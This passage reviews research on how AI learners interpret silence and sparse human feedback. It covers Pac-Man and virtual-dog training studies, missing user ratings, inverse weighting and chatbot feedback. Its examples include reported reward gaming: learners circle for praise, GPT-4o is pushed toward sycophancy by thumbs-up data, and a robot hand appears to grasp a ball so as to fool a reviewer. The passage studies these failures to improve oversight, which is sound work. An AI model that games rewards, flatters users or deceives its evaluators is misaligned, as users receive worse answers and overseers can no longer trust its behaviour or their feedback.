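The next table shows the learner's average score over 1,000 games on two boards. The learner gained 500 points for winning and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for dying and 1 for each step.

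| Source of judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with no rule about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant it could have done better | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful. The scores in the table apparently leave silence out, which could explain the drop. These people had been told to keep quiet about reasonably good moves, so they expressed much of their approval through silence, which the learner ignored.

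Cederborg and colleagues report small margins of error, at most about 7 points, but they treat each person's 30 training runs as separate observations. The results would probably vary more with a new group of 13 people than these margins suggest.

The researchers then varied how the learner interpreted silence. The learner did best when it counted silence as "good", even with judgements from the people who had been told that silence meant Pac-Man could have done better.

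Cederborg and colleagues point out a weakness in this finding. The recordings showed the researchers playing, and they won some of the games, whereas a player that moves at random nearly always dies. The learner did significantly better when every recorded move was labeled "good", regardless of what people had thought of it, than when every move was labeled "bad". Counting silence as approval therefore helped partly because it made the learner copy fairly competent play.

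The dog and Pac-Man results are compatible if we separate what silence says about an action from how good the action was likely to be anyway. Suppose a trainer is twice as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one. If 80% of the recorded moves are good, a move that met with silence is still good with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.67.

After the trainer's silence, the chance that the action was right is lower than 80% but higher than the 50% the learner assigns to a move nobody judged, so the learner does better to count the silence as mild approval. An untrained dog choosing among four sides is right only 25% of the time, so the same silence from the same trainer would leave its action with a 14% chance of being right.

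The instructions may also have helped. People who pressed "bad" only for serious mistakes clearly warned the learner about the moves most likely to get it killed. If it treated every other move as acceptable, it learned less about which moves were best but could still learn to avoid the ghost.

### Why people beat the simulated trainer

The simulated trainer in Cederborg and colleagues' study had a policy that always won. It gave positive feedback on moves that matched this policy and negative feedback on moves that didn't. It gave no feedback only on moves it had never encountered while learning the policy.

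People's judgements nevertheless raised the learner's score about twice as much as the simulated trainer's did on the first board, and three times as much on the second. In individual verdicts, the simulated trainer objected to moves that belonged to other ways of winning, while people could approve of several good strategies. The simulated trainer still helped because it was reliable when only one move would escape the ghost.

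This comparison suggests that a learner does worse when its trainer objects to good alternatives, like the driving instructor who said "no" to the side street. It doesn't show that people are better than every simulated trainer, since one that knew every winning move might well have beaten them. A trainer who has one policy in mind and speaks only to praise can also mislead the learner, because her silence after a good alternative will look like a sign that it was wrong.

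### Feedback as comment or as payment

A designer who scores praise as +1 assumes that people use it as a reward, to make an action worth repeating, but they might instead use it to tell the learner that the action was right. Both uses look the same when there is only one action to teach. Ho and colleagues distinguished the two with a task in which a learner could collect rewards by going round in circles.

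A virtual dog starts in one corner of a yard of nine tiles and has to reach a house in the opposite corner by following a path round a garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The dog can also go up, up and right, then turn down through the garden and back to the start. This loop has three good steps along the path, two bad steps in the garden and one good step out of it. If the trainer praises each good step as strongly as they scold each bad one, the dog gets a net positive reward from every loop, as in the positive circuits that Knox and Stone described.

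In the first experiment, 39 people saw every possible step once, each taken by a different dog, and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (treats), with "doing nothing" in the middle. Of these people, 36 gave responses that would have rewarded a dog for going round at least one loop. The six-step loop was worth +1.20 on average. People seemed aware of how a dog would feel about this, since 35 of the 39 thought, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

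The labels on the scale made little difference. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people, half of whom could give only physical responses, such as a rub or a biscuit, and half only verbal ones. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group, so people apparently used a biscuit to mean "yes" much as they used praise.

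People didn't all mean the same thing by their feedback. About 15 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 or so praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. (The split depends on the grouping method. An earlier analysis by Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, put 17 people in each group.) For the second group, praise meant "allowed" rather than "right", so a learner that assumed every praised step was part of the best route could go the wrong way.

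In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog that improved over several simulated days and then walked the six-step loop on the last day. Ho and colleagues found that 24 of them still gave the dog more reward than punishment over the loop, with an average total of +0.67. When the dog had a full week of perfect days before the loop, people were praising correct steps less by the end of that week, and the average total was only about +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

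### Trainers rarely use silence as an incentive

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the learner actually responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues had 540 people train learners over ten simulated days. Some learners treated feedback as a comment on whether a step was correct, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible.

People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a comment on their actions reliably went into the house. Those that treated it as a reward tended to stay outside and collect praise. Among these reward collectors, the ones that could plan with a map of the yard were harder to teach than the ones that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that kept earning praise.

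The reward collectors could have learned the task. A simulated trainer taught it to every type of learner by rewarding only the final step into the house, punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and giving no feedback on the correct steps along the way. That silence was essential because it kept the dog from collecting rewards by walking up and down the path.

People didn't discover this method. They kept praising correct steps along the path and didn't cut their praise more for reward collectors than for other learners. In two of the three versions of the experiment, they gave slightly more praise to some of the learners that were exploiting it. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy named Alex, whom people had to teach to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

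Ten simulated days may be too short for people to work out what has gone wrong, and participants did not have to live with the results, as the owner of a real dog that walked in circles would. Ho and colleagues also compared only two broad types of learner, and neither type explains why so many people praised any step onto the path. But the results fit the strategy counts well, because in both, people seldom chose to stay silent about a success.

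*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical reason to treat feedback as a comment. In its example, a mentor praises a writer named Allen for short, clear sentences, but stops reading his work after he graduates. If Allen had written clearly only to earn praise, he should gradually stop, as an animal gives up a path where it no longer finds honey. But Allen keeps writing clearly because he took the praise as information about good writing, and the silence gives him no reason to change his mind.

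A trainer who expects her learner to think like Allen can stop praising a skill without worrying that the learner will lose it. But if the learner averages in a zero for every silence, it will eventually lose the skill.

### What human learners make of "nothing"

Psychologists had studied silence from the learner's side decades earlier. *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning* lists experiments by Buss, Buchwald, Spence and others, published between 1956 and 1966, that compared three ways of responding to people's choices.

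| Group | After a correct choice | After an incorrect choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | "Right" | "Wrong" |
| Right/nothing | "Right" | Nothing |
| Nothing/wrong | Nothing | "Wrong" |

Someone who knows which group she is in gets the same information in all three groups, because "nothing" always stands for the missing word. If the groups learn at different speeds, they must be using the silence differently, or the words themselves must have different effects.

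People can work out which group they are in from very little evidence if they know these are the only possibilities and the experimenter makes no mistakes. Suppose a student hears "wrong" after one choice and nothing after the next. This rules out right/wrong, where every choice gets a response, and right/nothing, where the experimenter never says "wrong", so the silence must mean "right". I-SABL, the algorithm that infers a trainer's strategy, makes the same kind of inference using probabilities.

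Students seem to learn more easily when silence means "right" than when it means "wrong". In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback*, Siegel and Downey gave college students a task in which they had to discover a concept. One group heard "right" after correct answers and nothing after errors, while the nothing/wrong group heard "wrong" after errors and nothing after correct answers. In such tasks, the nothing/wrong group may get more explicit signals because beginners make more errors. With four categories, for example, someone who guesses will be wrong three times in four, so that group gets three times as many signals at the start. Siegel and Downey expected the groups to do equally well once they controlled for how often people heard each word, but the nothing/wrong group still did significantly better.

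One possible explanation, which Siegel and Downey trace to Buss and Buss (1956), is that "wrong" punishes more strongly than "right" rewards. Another is that people start out assuming that silence means they were right. This assumption is correct for the nothing/wrong group, but the right/nothing group has to unlearn it. If the second explanation holds, the advantage comes from how people interpret silence rather than from the word "wrong".

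The word "right" may also slow learning, because people use it to mean "go on" as well as "correct". In one experiment on verbal conditioning, people who heard "right" or nothing learned significantly more slowly than people who heard "correct" or nothing. Those who heard "wrong" or "incorrect" also learned faster than the "right" group. Strong effects of punishment can't explain why "correct" worked better than "right".

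If the advantage of nothing/wrong holds more widely, trainers tend to leave out the signal that helps learners more. When Loftin and colleagues' volunteers left out one kind of signal, it was nearly always punishment, which gave their learner the right/nothing arrangement. Siegel and Downey's students learned better from nothing/wrong. But a dog trainer who avoids punishment may be happy to accept slower learning in return for a less frightened dog.

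### Silence that means nothing at all

An experimenter can also use silence to find out what a learner is thinking. Levine did this in *Hypothesis behavior by humans during discrimination learning* (1966) by including *blank trials*, on which people made a choice and got no feedback. Kenoyer (1970) explains in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* that the feedback on the other trials was fixed in advance.

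A few blank trials can reveal which rule a person is following. Suppose she has to pick one of two shapes each time, and the rule might concern colour, size or position. The three pairs are:

| Pair | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large black | Small white |
| 2 | Large white | Small black |
| 3 | Small black | Large white |

Someone who always picks black will go left, right, left. Someone who always picks the large shape will go left, left, right, and someone who always picks the left one will go left all three times. The opposite rules (white, small and right) give the opposite choices, so each of the six rules produces a different pattern.

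The method works only if people keep the same rule when they get no feedback. Someone who took silence to mean "wrong" would change her rule after every choice, and the pattern of her choices would be meaningless. If she took it to mean "right", she would keep her rule but become more confident in it with each blank trial, without learning anything new.

Levine's findings also bear on what people learn from "wrong". Some earlier theories assumed that a person who hears "wrong" picks the next rule at random from all the rules, including the one that just failed. With six rules, she would immediately retry the failed one a sixth of the time. Kenoyer reports that Levine's work led researchers to reject this assumption. People remember something about what they have ruled out, which a learner must do to find the answer by elimination.

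### What carries over from one task to another

People's readiness to respond to success seems fairly general. It held for volunteers and paid workers, and for learners that looked like dogs, robots, snakes and arrows. Their tendency to use praise as a comment held whether the learner was a dog or a child, and whether the praise was a biscuit or words. But most of this evidence comes from short sessions with cartoon learners on a screen, where a trainer had little else to do.

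How often people are silent depends much more on the setting. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people had to set a response before they could continue, and only about one response in ten was close to "doing nothing". The Pac-Man viewers could let a move pass without pressing anything, and did so three times in ten. Cobot's users, who were busy talking to each other, ignored about 95% of its actions. Silence that someone has to select is probably a considered judgement, while Cobot's users may not have noticed most of what it did. A learner trained on deliberate silence would therefore read far too much into the silence of Cobot's users.

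The benefit of treating silence as approval doesn't transfer between settings either, because it depends on how good the learner already is. It helped in Pac-Man, where most of the recorded moves were probably sensible, but it would have misled the untrained cartoon dog under most of its trainers. Cederborg and colleagues add that the best interpretation of silence may differ between people watching the same game. One person may be silent about moves that are acceptable but not ideal, and another about moves that are bad but not disastrous.

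Memory affects how much a learner can do with "wrong". *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning* questions how far some of the earliest results apply, because Thorndike used 200 items and both he and Tilton left a day between repetitions. A person told "right" has to remember one answer until the next day, while a person told "wrong" has to remember which answer failed and then guess again from the rest. "Wrong" would look more useful in an experiment with few items and short gaps, or with a machine learner that never forgets.

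Silence may matter most when learners can't yet judge their own work. Crandall (1963), who studied how adults' failure to react affects children, distinguished new situations from familiar ones. A child in a new situation depends on adults to find out what counts as success, so even the lack of a reaction may be informative. In a familiar situation, an adult's response can still strengthen a habit, but it probably tells the child much less. Similarly, a pianist who can hear her own wrong notes has less need to wonder why her teacher said nothing.

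## Correcting for missing and one-sided ratings

A learner with one trainer can work out the trainer's strategy from a long record of feedback. A chatbot may have millions of users, most of whom never rate an answer, so it has no such record for any one of them. The few who do rate answers may also differ from the rest.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are bad. Users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they rate 10% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. The developer then sees 20 thumbs-down, 8 thumbs-up and 972 answers with no rating.

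If she looks only at the ratings, 20 of 28 answers, or 71%, seem bad. If she counts silence as approval, only 2% seem bad, and she misses 180 bad answers. She learns almost nothing from the silence, because 18.5% of the 972 unrated answers are bad, compared with 20% of all answers.

These ratings are *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of a rating being absent depends on what it would have been. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with data that are missing at random, where the chance depends only on what the analyst can see. Suppose users rated coding answers more often than recipes, but within each topic rated good and bad answers equally often. The developer could then work out the share of bad answers in each topic and weight each share by the number of answers on that topic. This weighting doesn't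 help if users are ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, whatever the topic.

### Inverse weighting

If the developer knows how often users rate good and bad answers, she can correct for the difference. Each thumbs-down stands for 10 bad answers (1/0.10), and each thumbs-up stands for 100 good ones (1/0.01). The 20 thumbs-down therefore represent 200 bad answers, and the 8 thumbs-up represent 800 good ones.

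Survey statisticians have long used *inverse propensity weighting*. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to recommender systems and proved that it gives the right result on average, as long as every item has some chance of getting a rating.

Any single estimate can still be far off. The same chatbot might by chance get 11 thumbs-up instead of 8, which would raise the estimate from 800 good answers to 1,100, more answers than the chatbot gave. Because the developer knows it gave 1,000, she would do better to weight only the thumbs-down, which are less erratic, and subtract the estimated number of bad answers from that total.

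If she assumes the wrong chance, her estimate is off by a factor of the true chance divided by the assumed one. For example, if she thinks users rate only 5% of bad answers, she will count the 20 thumbs-down as 400 bad answers. Schnabel and colleagues derive an error bound which suggests that deliberately overestimating very small chances can help. Counting each thumbs-up as 50 answers instead of 100 would make the estimate too low, but it would also halve its random swings.

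### When the chances are unknown or zero

Usually the developer doesn't know how often users rate good and bad answers, and she can't work it out from the ratings. The values in every row of this table would produce the same 20 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up from 1,000 answers.

| Share of bad answers that users rate | Share of good answers that users rate | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
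| 40% | 0.84% | 50 | 950 |
| 10% | 1% | 200 | 800 |
| 4% | 1.6% | 500 | 500 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 800 | 200 |

With a million answers she would know the totals more precisely, but all four rows would still fit. To tell which row is right, she needs a fact from outside this data. If she knows that users are ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, she can count each thumbs-down a tenth as much as a thumbs-up. The 20 thumbs-down then count as 2, against 8 thumbs-up, which gives the correct share of bad answers, 20%.

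Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, found the same ambiguity in simulations. Using a public collection of answers, they treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users whose rating habits depended on the topic and on how satisfied they were. The plain average of the ratings was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without good outside information about how likely users were to rate were off by 22 to 33 points, while a model with rough outside information was off by 4 to 13.

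Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get this knowledge from the feedback channel, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. This needs care because, in the example, thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by 2.5 to 1, but a bad answer is 10 times as likely to get a rating as a good one. A developer who used the observed ratio of 2.5 in place of 10 would conclude that half the answers were bad, whatever the true share was.

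Inverse weighting also fails if users can't see a fault. Suppose 50 of the 200 bad answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and nobody checks. Users treat these answers as good, so the developer gets about 15 thumbs-down instead of 20 and estimates that 150 answers are bad. Weighting can't recover the other 50, because they never receive a thumbs-down to multiply.

### Songs, films and coats

The best evidence about missing ratings comes from recommender systems, where researchers have sometimes collected ratings of randomly chosen items to compare with the ratings users choose to give. In 2006, Marlin and colleagues asked listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio to rate ten songs picked at random. They then estimated that the chance of a listener choosing to rate a song was about 1% for songs they would give one or two stars, 3% for three stars, 6% for four and 22.5% for five.

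This bias makes the songs look better than they are, the opposite of the bias in the chatbot example. Nearly two thirds of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But 78% said they rated songs they hated "very often", so reluctance to complain can't explain the low figures. A more likely reason is that listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they seldom heard the rest. A correction that works for one service could therefore worsen the bias on another.

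Marlin and colleagues built a model that used these estimated chances. Its predictions for randomly chosen songs were off by 0.71 stars on average, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored why ratings were missing. When the model had to learn the chances itself, it still beat the simpler model, but it did clearly worse than with the estimates from random ratings, even if it started from a good guess. It tended to treat nearly every missing rating as two stars.

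Schnabel and colleagues later used data from the same study. They set aside about 2,700 of the random ratings to estimate how likely a rating was to be observed, and inverse weighting cut the mean squared error on the rest from 1.891 to 0.989. In another test, 290 people shopped for a coat in a mock online store. The researchers estimated the chances from facts about the shoppers and the coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

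Ignoring the bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation with film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues made two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes. The mistakes in the first set were five-star predictions for one-star films, and those in the second were five-star predictions for four-star films. The first set was four times as inaccurate, but it looked much better than the second because simulated users hardly ever rated one-star films, which hid most of its mistakes. Inverse weighting ranked the two sets correctly.

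### How people react to chatbots

People rate chatbots even less often than in the example, where 2.8% of answers get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google and rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. They point out that pressing the button does almost nothing to help with the user's task.

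Users do react in other ways. The same 40,000 sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of the developers' messages, and it detected one in about 8% of turns, nearly always negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, defined feedback more broadly, to include any correction or request for missing detail. By that definition, more than half of users' messages later in a conversation contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

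These reactions supply some of the missing feedback, but they are probably missing not at random too, since a user who gives up in disgust sends no further message. They are also hard to detect: when Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise can also mislead, as some users in their data praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused.

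Copying an answer is another unspoken sign of approval, but not copying it is a poor sign of disapproval. If a user likes an answer with probability *p* and copies an answer she likes with probability *t*, the chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

Suppose *p* is 80%. If people copy half of the factual answers they like, an uncopied one still has a 67% chance of being liked. In casual chat, where they might copy one in twenty, the figure is 79%, so not copying is almost no evidence of dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a model to estimate the chance that each answer is liked and the chance that it is copied if liked. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right. The estimates are hard to get right because different combinations can produce the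 same copy rate. If users copy 8% of answers, they may like 80% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy most of them. The tests used simulated copying, so they don't show how well the method distinguishes these cases in practice.

A developer could also have a language model judge the unrated answers. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on conversations with known user reactions, and every model was better at recognising good answers than bad ones. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good answers and 61.5% of the bad ones. At those rates, it would flag 123 of the 200 bad answers in the example, along with 87 good ones. The total of 210 is close to the actual 200, even though the model would miss 77 bad answers. A judge that Hong and colleagues trained on users' reactions recognised 72% of bad answers, but only 82% of good ones.

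### Thumbs-up data and sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that adding them, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

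Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small trial with users went well, and OpenAI acted on the users' feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Inverse weighting couldn't have fixed this by itself. If people like flattery, a model rated on every answer will still learn to flatter.

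Flattery could also change how often people rate. Suppose a friendlier tone doubles the share of good answers that get a thumbs-up, from 1% to 2%, and has no other effect. The chatbot in the example then gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so the positive share of its ratings rises from 29% to 44% even though its answers are no more accurate. If the developer keeps her old weights, she will estimate that the chatbot gave 1,600 good answers, when it gave only 1,000 answers in total. Training a model on ratings can therefore make the developer's estimates of how often people rate good and bad answers out of date.

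### Asking for judgements

The developer can also collect better feedback, or make more of the feedback she has. The options rest on different assumptions.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements on a random sample | Nearly everyone replies and can see the faults | Much of the effort goes on ordinary answers |
| Judgements where the learner is unsure | The learner knows what it doesn't know | It may never ask about its blind spots |
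| An agreement about silence | People check every answer and keep to the agreement | Constant attention |
| Demonstrations, comparisons or corrections | People can produce or recognise better answers | More effort for each response |
| Treating the choice of feedback type as evidence | People choose the type for good reasons | Wrong conclusions if they choose by habit |
| Modelling what the trainer believed | The developer knows what the trainer saw and made of it | A detailed model that is hard to check |

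A random sample is the most direct remedy. If reviewers judge 100 of the 1,000 answers, picked at random, they will find about 20 bad ones, give or take 4, which suggests that about 200 of the 1,000 are bad. If the developer got 20 thumbs-down, then users rate about 10% of bad answers. She can use that figure to interpret later user ratings, which cost her nothing, until users' habits change. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes several methods that use a few random ratings in this way, because such ratings are too expensive to collect in bulk.

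The people who reply must still be a random sample of those asked. Suppose the developer asks 100 users instead of hiring reviewers, and 20 of them are dissatisfied. If 80% of the dissatisfied users reply but only 40% of the satisfied ones do, she gets 16 bad verdicts and 32 good ones, so a third of the verdicts are bad even though only a fifth of the users were dissatisfied. Asking users at random also won't reveal the invented sources, because users will still think those answers are good, so she needs reviewers who check the sources.

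Random samples are also inefficient for finding rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including it. The learner can instead ask about the answers it is least sure of. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives the general rule of asking whichever question the learner expects to be most informative. A reliable verdict on an answer that has a 50% chance of being bad gives 1 bit of information, compared with an average of 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%. But a learner that is confidently wrong about answers with invented sources would ask about them last.

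Verdicts on doubtful answers are a poor guide to overall quality, because the learner picked those answers for being doubtful. The developer can correct for this by choosing answers to review at random, with a higher chance for the doubtful ones. Suppose the learner marks 200 answers as doubtful, 120 of which are bad, and the other 800 include 80 bad ones. Reviewers check half of the doubtful answers and one in twenty of the rest, 140 in all. They should find about 60 bad answers in the first group and 4 in the second. Weighting each bad answer by the inverse of its chance of being checked gives 60 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 200, the true total. The method works well here because the developer set the chances herself, so she knows them exactly and can keep every one above zero.

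### Agreeing what silence means

Suppose users agreed to press thumbs-down on every bad answer, did so 90% of the time, and never pressed it on a good one. The developer would get 180 thumbs-down, and only 20 of the 820 answers without one would be bad. An unrated answer would then have a 2.4% chance of being bad, instead of 18.5%.

Millions of casual users are unlikely to keep such an agreement, but a few paid reviewers might. The developer could check by giving the reviewers answers she knows are bad and counting how many they reject. The test answers need to include hard-to-spot faults, because a reviewer's blind spots don't average out as random lapses do. The learner also has to follow the agreement. In the Pac-Man study, people who had been told that silence meant approval gave less useful explicit judgements, apparently because they left much of their approval unspoken.

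### Asking for more than a rating

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that designers rely too heavily on asking people to compare two outputs, and could also use demonstrations, corrections and comments. A comparison shows which output is better, but both may be bad. A person who can produce a good output can demonstrate it directly.

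The most useful type of feedback can change during training. In simulations of an agent crossing a grid, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* found that demonstrations taught the learner most at the start, when it knew little about the aim, and that comparisons were more useful later for working out the details. A learner that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

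Written comments can carry more information than a score. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two responses that might both score 0.8, one "redundant but correct" and the other compact but full of typos. They train a model to predict which response would have drawn a given comment, then ask it for a response that would draw a favourable one. In effect, the model weights each response's usual probability by the chance that it would get that comment. Suppose the model normally gives a short answer 10% of the time and a long one 90% of the time, and a reviewer would call 90% of the short answers "correct and concise" but only 10% of the long ones. Asking for a "correct and concise" answer then raises the probability of a short one from 10% to 50%. In pilot experiments, the approach matched or beat strong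 methods that train on scores.

Comments from ordinary users have been less reliable. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained on the rewritten answers. This helped with short test questions written by researchers, but not with longer, more complex ones.

Richer feedback also doesn't correct for who responds. If the 20 users who pressed thumbs-down each wrote a paragraph instead, the developer would learn much more about those 20 answers but nothing about the 180 bad ones that drew no response. The extra effort might also discourage some of the 20 from responding.

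### The choice of feedback type as evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* draws evidence from the type of feedback a person chooses by modeling her response as two decisions. She first picks a type, and is more likely to pick one that tends to lead to better outcomes. She then decides what to say or do within that type.

In the paper's example, a robot is heading for a goal near some lava, and a person can either switch it off or correct its path. Suppose every correction would take the robot through the lava. A correction is then worth 2 points less than stopping if lava is harmful, and 2 points more if it is harmless. With one setting of the formula, the person switches the robot off 88% of the time if lava is harmful and 12% of the time if it is harmless. Switching it off is therefore evidence of about 7 to 1 that lava is harmful, even though she never said so. If she corrects the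 robot's path when she could have switched it off, the robot can infer that reaching the goal matters to her.

This inference goes wrong if people don't choose so carefully. If the person picks between the two at random, her choice gives no information about lava, and the robot has become 7 to 1 more confident for no reason. In the paper's simulations, learners that assumed people chose deliberately did badly when people didn't. When people did choose with some care, misjudging how much care they took mattered much less.

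Chatbot users probably choose which feedback to give mostly by convenience. In Hong and colleagues' sample, repeated requests outnumbered dislikes by about 159 to 1, and a repeated request at least gets the user another answer. A developer who read the missing dislikes as a sign that users were only mildly annoyed would be mistaking an effect of the interface's design for evidence of how users felt. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* suggests including the person's effort in the model, which would help if the developer could estimate it.

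### What the trainer believed

None of these methods reveals the invented sources if everyone who judges the answers believes the sources are real. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a response to what the person thought had happened. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because this looked like grasping on video. If the learner accounts for the person's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat her praise as a reason to grasp balls.

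The model describes behaviour by its features, such as "gives a correct answer" or "invents a source". Each feature has a value to the person giving feedback, and her score is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to her and an invented source is worth −3. She gives 1 to an answer that seems correct and −2 to a similar one in which she notices an invented source. The learner can work out from the difference that an invented source is worth −3. When she gives 1 to an answer whose invented source she missed, the learner can correct the score to −2.

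The learner can do this only if the person giving feedback sometimes notices invented sources. If she never believes that a source is invented, the learner can't tell from her feedback whether she minds. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs, across everything she observes, vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

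The learner also has to know which sources are invented and which ones she noticed. Lang and Forré first assume that the learner knows the person's features and beliefs exactly, then show that a less exact model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. They haven't tested this proposal with real feedback.
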